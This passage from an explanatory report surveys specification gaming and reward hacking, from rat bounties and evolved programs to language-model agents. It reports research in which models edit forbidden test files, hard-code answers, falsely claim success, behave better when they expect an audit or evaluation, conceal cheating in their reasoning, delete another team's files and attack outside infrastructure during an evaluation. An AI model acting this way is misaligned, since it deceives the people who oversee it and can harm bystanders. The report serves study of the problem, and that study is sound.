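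Researchers can draw these curves because they have a gold score on both sides of the peak. An organisation that measures its intended goal independently could likewise notice when it has passed the peak, even if it cannot locate the peak in advance. This helps little if the measure is slow or the harm is permanent.

Maier and colleagues have weaker support for their claim that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed errors, which is evidence against the claim, at least for those reward models. Imperfect training can be dangerous, but it might also limit harm. In the content feed, the steepest losses came in the last 1% of the proxy's rise, which a system that optimises imperfectly might never reach.

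*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines the extreme case of a system capable enough to reach that last 1%, and compares two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot that runs an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, because it is competent enough to do so.

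Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes will provably cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids this and still yields valuable results.

The proof by Marklund and colleagues relies on a model in which the vast majority of outcomes are nearly worthless, so maximising the wrong objective almost certainly leads to one of them. Readers who expect realistic objectives to leave most of the world intact will find the conclusion less convincing. Marklund and colleagues also note that most reward hacking reported so far has been benign, and that designers could typically fix it by changing the objective.

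### Rats, typists and newborn opossums

This problem also occurs outside computing. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, by John and colleagues, proposes a single account of proxy failure in institutions, markets, brains and evolution. In this account, a *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats and paid residents one cent per tail. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, and some residents began to breed rats. When the programme ended, the breeders released their rats, and the rat population surged.

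John and colleagues argue that pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and can be produced in ways that don't serve the goal. More complex systems are likely to offer more of these ways, which are often easier than serving the goal. They acknowledge that the claim about complexity still needs rigorous testing.

A flawed objective can be exploited without anyone intending it. The American company Lincoln Electric once paid typists by the keystroke, and some reportedly took deliberate advantage by tapping a single key through their lunch hour. Newborn opossums exploit a similar flaw without knowing it. A mother may bear more young than she has teats (one researcher counted 18 newborns competing for 13), and only those that reach a teat survive. The race tests health, but it also favours newborns that grow strong forearms at the expense of the rest of the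 body.

Pressure on a proxy doesn't always make it diverge from the goal, and John and colleagues stress that the divergence is often only partial. Inflated school grades can still carry some information. Some animal signals are so closely tied to health that an unhealthy animal can't fake them. A company whose internal targets stray too far from profit loses money and may go bankrupt, which gives its managers a reason to fix the targets. Economists have also found that employers should reward a proxy less strongly when it captures the goal less well, which helps to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages.

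A stated objective can diverge from the intended goal for longest where the regulator faces no outside pressure to correct it. John and colleagues cite some human social institutions as an example. A public agency that sets a bad objective for an optimising system may face no such pressure, since no competitor will replace it.

One commentary published with the article objects to the word "failure", because whether something has failed depends on whose goals count. Addiction, for example, is a failure for the person even though the brain's dopamine system is working as it should. John and colleagues largely accept this point, since they tie each claim of failure to the goal of a particular regulator. The commentary also suggests that proxy failure occurs when one adaptive system tries to control another, which adjusts in response. That fits the rat breeders well but is too narrow as a general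 account, because the hospital's 1,000 scheduling rules did not adjust to anything and the search still picked a worthless one.

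## How do systems game a stated objective?

A system can game its objective by satisfying the letter of it in a way nobody wanted, by exploiting a fault in the process that measures the result, or by changing the measurement itself. The route matters because each calls for a different repair. Suppose a clinic's software earns a point for every attended appointment:

| Route | What the software might do | What the clinic would have to repair |
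|---|---|---|
| Satisfying the letter | Split one consultation into three short visits | The objective, so that it counts patients treated |
| Exploiting a faulty measurement | Send patients to a check-in desk whose scanner counts some of them twice | The scanner |
| Changing the measurement | Mark absent patients as present in the records | The software's access to the records |

### Evolved programs and a racing boat

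The early cases involved systems that understood neither language nor what their designers wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many of them from researchers in evolutionary computation. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and selected them for speed over the ground, hoping for new ways of walking. Some evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which counted as fast movement.

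A system can game its objective without intending to. Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring them higher for putting less force on the aircraft. Some controllers applied a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero, so they earned perfect scores for landings that would have been disastrous. In a program-repair experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers kept in text files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to it and the other programs.

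In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), OpenAI described training a reinforcement-learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players are supposed to finish the course quickly. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and did not finish the course, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

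### Where language models pick up gaming

Language models can game a faulty reward during training or a user's instructions after release. The forum post *confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that either can happen without the other. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, earned reward in training but wasn't a way of cheating on any task a user had set.

Researchers disagree about how training leads to gaming after release. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models unseen problems in an environment built so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, searching the project's history and then more obscure places. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answers did leak.

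Another forum post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, suggests a broader cause. Reinforcement learning may teach models to persist, look for unusual solutions and try approaches that are unlikely to work when they have nothing better. These habits are useful, but they also make gaming more likely. If Gui is right, developers could prevent much of the problem by fixing the leaks in their training environments, but if these general habits are the cause, even clean training could produce models that game their objectives.

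### The safety gridworlds revisited

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games for testing reinforcement-learning agents. Several of the games have two scores. The *observed reward* is the objective given to the agent, and the *hidden score* measures whether the agent did what the designers wanted.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the games into text and tested four language models, each over 100 episodes of up to 50 moves. The models had not been trained on the games. The prompt showed the grid, the agent's symbol and the possible moves, but described no goal, reward or safety rule.

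| Game | Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a hazard. Crossing always lowers the hidden score, but it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, the agent can water the plants or use a bucket that makes them all look watered. Boat Race rewards the agent for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini often stepped on and off a single arrow, and in one episode it continued after its written reasoning described the back-and-forth movement.

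Çağatan and Zhao conclude that gaming emerges without task-specific training. The table only partly supports this. Models given no description of the reward could hardly have been aiming at it, and in Absent Supervisor all four took the short path whether or not a supervisor was there. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini's loop earned less observed reward than Qwen did by completing laps as intended, so it was a poor strategy even by the stated objective. Good scores did not reliably indicate understanding either. In a game that tests whether a model accepts interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an item to collect.

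Leaving out the goal explains some of the failures. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. That is still far below the 48 that the Thinking version reached without being told.

Their training experiments give stronger evidence because the observed reward did shape behaviour. They used GRPO to train four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score, without the gap that appeared later. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models then settled into the back-and-forth loop, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned about 24 by completing laps, so the observed reward barely distinguished racing from moving back and forth.

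In Absent Supervisor, two of three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an observed score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. In the original game, crossing loses the agent 30 points and the supervisor is away half the time. Under those rules, the smaller model's scores fit an agent that always crosses, and the larger model's fit one that goes round when the supervisor is present and crosses when the supervisor is away. The larger model had the better hidden score, but an inspector watching it play would have seen only the good behaviour.

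Çağatan and Zhao trace these failures to a lack of exploration. The models could already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they settled on a shortcut before they tried anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this, and a longer record of past moves, finer feedback on individual moves and a bonus for varied output did not prevent it. Training worked well at every model size in a game where the reward matched the designers' goal. The researchers had to stop the runs of the 14-billion-parameter models on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor before they fully converged.

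### The effect of reasoning training

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tests larger models in eight settings that look more like ordinary work, five of which involve no coding. In a data-entry setting, one of the files that should describe a task is empty, and the checking program checks only the answer's format, so a model can game it by inventing an answer. In a sales setting, the model can reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. Two programming settings include a test whose expected output is wrong. Every frontier model in the study gamed most of the settings at least some of the time.

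To isolate the effect of training, the study compares four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek V3 and R1 are one pair. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. These increases are relative, so a rate of 20% would rise to about 26% at the low end and 54% at the high end. The smallest rise was in a pair whose starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models.

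On average, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. The large rise in coding fits Gui's account, since these models trained on coding problems. The rise elsewhere suggests that something more general also carried over. The study cannot separate these two effects, partly because outsiders cannot inspect how frontier models were trained. Differences in ability also complicate the comparison, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the data-entry setting to game it.

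Raising a model's reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed the objective more overall at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three, and every model had at least one setting where it gamed less at high effort.

### Learning what the grader accepts

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) investigated what a model learns before its gaming becomes visible. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming problems in their main experiments, rewarding it for the share of tests it passed in an incomplete set with three known weaknesses. They used a complete set, kept out of training, to check whether the programs worked. They counted a program as gaming if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete set and less than 10% on the complete one.

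The researchers saved copies of the model throughout training and questioned each copy about the same collection of programs. They asked whether each program solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and, if the grader would accept a program that failed the task, why. Two other language models scored the answers, and people checked a sample.

The model began to assess correctness at about step 27 of training, to predict the grader's verdict at about step 47, and to explain how a program could exploit the grader at about step 103. Sustained gaming, defined as gaming in at least a quarter of its programs at two checks in a row, began only at about step 164. By the end, the pass rate on the flawed tests had reached 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests had peaked at 49% and then fallen to 12%.

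The model also became less likely to defend programs that gamed the tests. At step 40, it defended them as correct in 82% of cases. By step 200, it defended them in 14% of cases and acknowledged that the output was wrong in 74%. Its written reasoning during training omitted about a third of the exploit reasoning that direct questions brought out.

These answers gave early warning of gaming while the rate of gaming was still low. Among copies that gamed less than 5% of the time, those that rarely showed all three abilities together were still gaming about 5% of the time 20 steps later, while those that often showed them together had reached 37%.

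The researchers also took a copy that was gaming 40% of the time and switched its reward to the complete tests. Gaming fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's answers about the grader hardly changed. When the flawed reward returned, sustained gaming came back in 22 steps instead of 164. A regulator who tested the model while the complete tests were in use would have seen a low rate of gaming and learned little about how quickly it could return.

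A model's answers to direct questions about a grader show that it can reason about the grader when asked, but not that it does so while writing a program. To test whether it does, Beigi and colleagues suppressed the internal activity patterns associated with the three abilities. Gaming fell by 26 percentage points, while ordinary coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%, so the patterns seem to contribute to gaming. Ordinary failures also increased. All of this evidence comes from coding tasks in which the researchers had planted weaknesses, and models may learn about other kinds of grader differently.

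### Gaming or a reasonable reading?

A system that follows an unclear instruction in an unexpected way may not be gaming anything. This objection came up in a dispute about models playing chess. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) instructed models to win against a powerful chess engine. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game by default. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after a hint that normal play would not work.

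Critics replied that the models were told to win, and that editing a file is not cheating in many ordinary situations. They argued that someone locked in a room and told that the only way out is to beat the engine would feel free to tamper with it. Defenders answered that the models' situation was not much like this, and that "hacking" is a fair word for what the models did.

Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested the objection on OpenAI's Astra model. The original prompt described an evaluation of "your ability to play chess". Astra used a separate chess engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output. Minh Hoang pointed out that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When the prompt referred to "your own reasoning" instead, Astra used the engine in only one of ten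 games and lost the other nine.

The new wording did not forbid the engine, so the change is hard to explain as obedience to a ban. Minh Hoang had tried 41 versions of the prompt but ran the most promising ones again on fresh games, which guards against choosing a version that did well by chance. Ten games is still a small sample, and engine use in one of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 45%.

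In a larger experiment, reported in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) applied theories from criminology to seven models. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests. One test in each task contradicted the specification, so a program that followed the specification could not pass all five. They told the model to follow the specification, said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and prohibited changes to the test file. They counted a run as cheating if the model edited the tests or made its program pass the faulty one.

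Two Claude models never cheated, but the other five did. In a follow-up experiment, Ozer and Nti added a short passage giving the specification priority over a test that contradicts it. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 follow-up runs, whereas the five had cheated in 88% of the matching original runs. In 279 of the follow-up runs, the model left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict.

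The addition that Ozer and Nti describe as one sentence of clarification also banned the models from changing their code to fit the faulty test, and a further sentence made reporting a conflict an acceptable outcome. The experiment can't separate the effects of the ranking, the ban and the permission to report a conflict. But it shows that all seven models could act honestly on these tasks, so the cheating did not come from a lack of ability.

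### What the models' behaviour suggests about intent

The models' reasoning suggests that they had not simply misread the instructions. In 97% of the 467 cheating runs, the reasoning noted a conflict between the test and the specification. In 34% it described the model's own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35% it discussed whether somebody would notice. In 27 runs a model edited the test file, which the instructions had plainly prohibited.

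The models also differed in what they reported afterwards. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cheated in 83 of 120 runs but clearly explained the conflict in 70 of those. That looks like a debatable but openly disclosed judgement about which instruction to follow. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs and never clearly explained the conflict. In about half of them, it wrote or implied that the program met the specification, which an unclear instruction doesn't excuse, even if it might excuse the program itself.

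A note that a human auditor would review every file change reduced cheating by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43% and by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a similar drop in Claude Fable 5.2 when the prompt mentioned a test of agent behaviour. A model that sincerely believed its approach was allowed would have less reason to change it under observation. But a warning about audits also hints at what the user cares about, so it may work partly as another clarification. The note had no such effect on the DeepSeek and Qwen models, and its effect across the five models in the planned analysis was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

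A model can also recognise a conflict without knowing that the user would object. The models had two instructions they could not both satisfy, and "accepted when all tests pass" strongly suggests which one counts. Ozer and Nti make no claim about inner experience and describe the result as a difference in how models resolve a conflict the operator did not foresee, which is all the evidence supports.

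Deliberate gaming would not show that a model pursues reward for its own sake. In the comments on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one reader cites a model that had to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zeros. The reader thinks this looks more like pursuit of the score itself than most cases. Another thinks current evidence suggests that models do not purely pursue reward, but that reinforcement learning could push more capable ones partly in that direction.

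Clear instructions do not always work as well as they did for Ozer and Nti. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* also includes programming tasks with a faulty test. In those tasks, an explicit instruction not to hard-code answers reduced gaming only modestly. The models were older than Ozer and Nti's, many of the problems were harder, and the instruction banned one exploit but did not specify what should take priority. Ozer and Nti's tasks were all small and contained the same kind of conflict, so their 280 clean runs are weak evidence of how models would handle other conflicts.

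In both clarified-instruction experiments, the researchers also knew which exploit to expect, which users do not. Minh Hoang had seen Astra use the engine and could then search for a wording that worked. A commenter on the chess experiment objected that anyone who relies on a model for real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. Ozer and Nti likewise advise testing, before deployment, how a model resolves conflicts that its instructions do not settle.

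## How often do current AI models game their objectives?

In tests published in 2026, models gamed their objectives in anywhere from under 1% to about 80% of attempts. The rate depends as heavily on the test as on the model.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results, on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

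Gray Swan counts cases where an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams share. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. It would have done very well if free space had been the only measure.

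| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models with downloadable weights had gaming rates between 16.6% and 44.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, but the developer's name alone is a poor guide to a model's rate. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer needs the result for the exact model it plans to use.

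The test distinguishes models at opposite ends of the table much better than models ranked next to each other. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon fall just outside that range, and they also have margins of error.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a concentrated problem. A model that scores 0.8% could be cheating about once in 125 runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. For a company whose work resembles that one scenario, the 20% is the relevant figure. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps companies check for this.

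Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A low cheating rate is weak evidence about other risks. On Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest.

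### Cheating on cybersecurity tests

Five months earlier, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment. It may hack, but only within a defined scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it serves as a shortcut to the goal and either falls outside that scope or breaks an explicit rule. Examples include searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that is not the target and probing the test software for the answer. AISI's use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

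All five models that AISI tested attempted to cheat without being prompted to (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Over 475 runs per model, the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Sampling error alone is about two to three percentage points either way for each model, so GPT-5.4's rate can be distinguished from Mythos Preview's but not from GPT-5.5's.

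These are minimum figures. AISI used a language model to review each run, and this monitor may have missed some cases.

In one evaluation, a configuration error by AISI made the task impossible to solve. The model under test wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

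In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, all but one of the models cheated, and 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. As a measure of hacking skill, the average pass rate was therefore more than 50% too high, and some models' scores were up to five times too high.

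Earlier audits found little cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, examined runs on 40 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and counted the tasks that an agent solved by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. It identified three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models, which Kouremetis puts at 0.3% of the logs. This count leaves out other ways to cheat, and the models NIST examined were older.

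### Why the rates differ between tests

Researchers calculate cheating rates from different totals. Under the ordinary prompt, Kouremetis had 506 runs. About 210 passed, and about 78 of those involved cheating, which is 37% of passes but only 15% of runs. AISI also counts failed attempts to cheat, which neither percentage includes.

Tests also differ in the opportunities they offer. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, collects several results for closely related models:

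- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to game about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a test called MirrorCode, often by trying to steal the grading rubric.
- On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic documented only 18 runs in which the same model tried to recover the answer key. Two succeeded.
- The coding company Cursor had another model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

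Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because each one measures how a model behaved when a particular shortcut was available, and many everyday tasks have no such shortcut.

The method of detection also matters. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three methods on programming problems where cheating was easy: running extra tests the agent had not seen, asking a language model to judge the work, and checking whether the agent had edited the test files. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added very little. Unclear cases are harder to judge, and two careful reviewers can reach different totals because they define cheating differently.

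Instructions can substantially change how often models cheat. Kouremetis first told the models to solve each task legitimately, without searching for the solution online, then tried a stricter prompt that listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating dropped from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the stricter prompt, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining cases shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. Four models cheated more when given a prompt against it, although some of those increases may be due to chance, because with 23 tasks per prompt, one extra case raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points.

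An agent's surroundings can affect whether it cheats more than its instructions do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. The agents worked on tasks with visible tests and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

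Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Most published rates of gaming come from agents working alone. If Vaid's results hold in commercial use, a company that runs hundreds of agents on a shared project could see far more gaming than those rates. It would also need to remove any cheat it detects from the shared record, as well as reject it.

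### What a lower rate can mean

A model's measured rate of gaming can fall because the model behaves better, because it recognises more tests as tests, or because its gaming has become harder to detect. The invented figures below show how each change could cut a reported rate from 16% to 4%. They assume the model never cheats in a test it recognises.

| Case | Cheating in real use | Tests the model recognises | Cheating the monitor catches | Reported rate |
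|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 20% | 0% | 80% | 16% |
| Better behaviour | 5% | 0% | 80% | 4% |
| Better recognition of tests | 20% | 75% | 80% | 4% |
| Less visible gaming | 20% | 0% | 20% | 4% |

Two of the three newer models would cheat real users as often as before, but a regulator who saw only the last column would think all three had improved equally.

Some of the recent improvement may well be real. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's scenarios, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic could not have trained the newer model on these scenarios because they are private. They may still be recognisable as tests, which could make the cheating rate lower than it would be in ordinary use.

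OpenAI writes on its alignment research blog that current models' awareness of being evaluated has affected tests of how well they behave. In December 2026 the company said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that a scenario is a test.

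Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less in peralice's November 2026 tests when the prompt mentioned a test. Its 4.1% cheating rate on Gray Swan's scenarios could therefore be lower than its rate in ordinary work, depending on how many of those scenarios it treated as tests.

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, describes an experiment in which researchers removed reasoning where a model noted that it was being evaluated. Covert misbehaviour then increased. Covert misbehaviour is a wider category than gaming, but the experiment shows that recognising an evaluation can cause a model to behave better.

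The same question arises for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported that it misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the largest reductions came in areas close to a recent and embarrassing incident, while misbehaviour remained comparable in more realistic test environments. On this reading, the model had learned to behave well where it expected scrutiny. Gray Swan's result is some evidence that this is not true of GPT-6.2 Astra, because an outside company wrote the scenarios and kept them private, though a model could recognise those scenarios too.

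Less visible gaming is the hardest possibility to rule out. When AISI asked models about runs in which they had attempted to cheat, the models did not reliably acknowledge the attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence, because it often did not mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the attempt. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead with it.

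AISI can still often detect cheating by combining its monitor with manual review, but it expects these methods may become less effective as models improve. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* calls fewer attempts with better concealment the frightening combination. That seems right from an overseer's point of view, because rare cases give reviewers less to learn from and a low reported rate makes it harder to justify paying to look for cheating.

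### Evidence on causes

Capability alone does not seem to explain gaming. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and gaming in its cyber tests, and concluded that the details of each model's training matter a great deal.

The comparison of two DeepSeek models mentioned earlier suggests that reinforcement learning encourages gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that required software tools. Each task offered a natural shortcut, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby data or tampering with a function used in the evaluation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took such shortcuts about 23 times as often as DeepSeek-V3 (13.9% against 0.6%). DeepSeek built both models from the same pretrained network but trained R1-Zero on reasoning problems purely by reinforcement learning.

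The gap between V3 and R1-Zero could partly reflect that DeepSeek trained V3 on examples of good answers but skipped that stage for R1-Zero. The study of four pairs of models in the previous section found a much smaller relative change, with gaming rising by 32% to 170% after reinforcement learning. Its DeepSeek pair used R1, which did learn from examples. The two studies also used different tasks, and a ratio grows very large when the starting rate is close to zero.

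Gaming can also spread without reinforcement learning. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to imitate examples of gaming that did only minor harm. Its rate of successful gaming on tasks that involved serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. When they trained it only on tasks without oversight, its rate of successful gaming on tasks where it had to evade oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The effect was weaker in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

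All the tasks in that study were artificial and similarly structured, so the model did not have to generalise far. Even so, the result is a warning for developers who tolerate small cheats in training because they seem harmless.

Anthropic reported a related finding in August 2026. According to Faisal's summary, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* notes that Anthropic had deliberately created a reward-seeking version of Claude for this research, one that pursues high scores for their own sake. The study is therefore evidence of what such training can lead to, not of how common reward-seeking is among ordinary models.

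The same commentary reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from the training data. This fits Gui's explanation that coding models game their objectives because their training environments are faulty. It also suggests that at least one leading developer had not yet solved the problem in training.

### Gaming outside the test environment

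When AI models game a test, they can harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

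There is much less evidence from everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled 217 of them, or 6%, as reward hacking. It also labelled 87 as faking a metric and 45 as tampering with tests, though a report can have several labels. It rated the harm as negligible or minor in about 79% of all the reports and as severe in 121.

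That 6% is a share of complaints, not of tasks. Nobody has verified the reports, and they include only failures that a user noticed and chose to write about. Successful gaming is likely to go unreported because the user thinks the work is finished.

An organisation that uses agents could estimate how often they game their objectives by having people check a random sample of completed tasks. If the checkers found no gaming in 300 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, even if they never overlooked a case. At 10,000 tasks a day, that would be about 100 gamed results.

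## Do systems that only predict avoid these problems?

Systems that only predict avoid some of these problems. They do not search for actions that score well, so they have far less chance to game an objective than the agents in the previous section. But people can still choose the wrong thing for them to predict, the predictions can change the outcomes they describe, and someone can build an optimiser on top of the system.

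### Predictions used to decide about people

Public agencies and companies already base many decisions about individuals on forecasts. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call this practice *predictive optimisation*, which they define as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers a college that admits applicants because a model forecasts good first-year grades, but not one whose model copies the past decisions of its admissions officers, because that model doesn't forecast a future outcome.

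Despite the name, nothing in such a system searches for the best decision. Developers optimise the model for accuracy, and the organisation then treats an accurate forecast as a good enough reason to act. Wang and colleagues argue that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer shows how it avoids seven flaws:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so support aimed at keeping her is wasted |
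| The model predicts a stand-in for what matters | Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show only who was arrested |
| The training data do not match the place of use | A pre-trial tool led to excessive detention in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Models that forecast missed court dates can give people with the same true risk very different scores |
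| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS, which estimates defendants' risk of reoffending, has different false-positive rates for different groups |
| People cannot effectively contest decisions | A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data |
| People adapt to the model | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their own |

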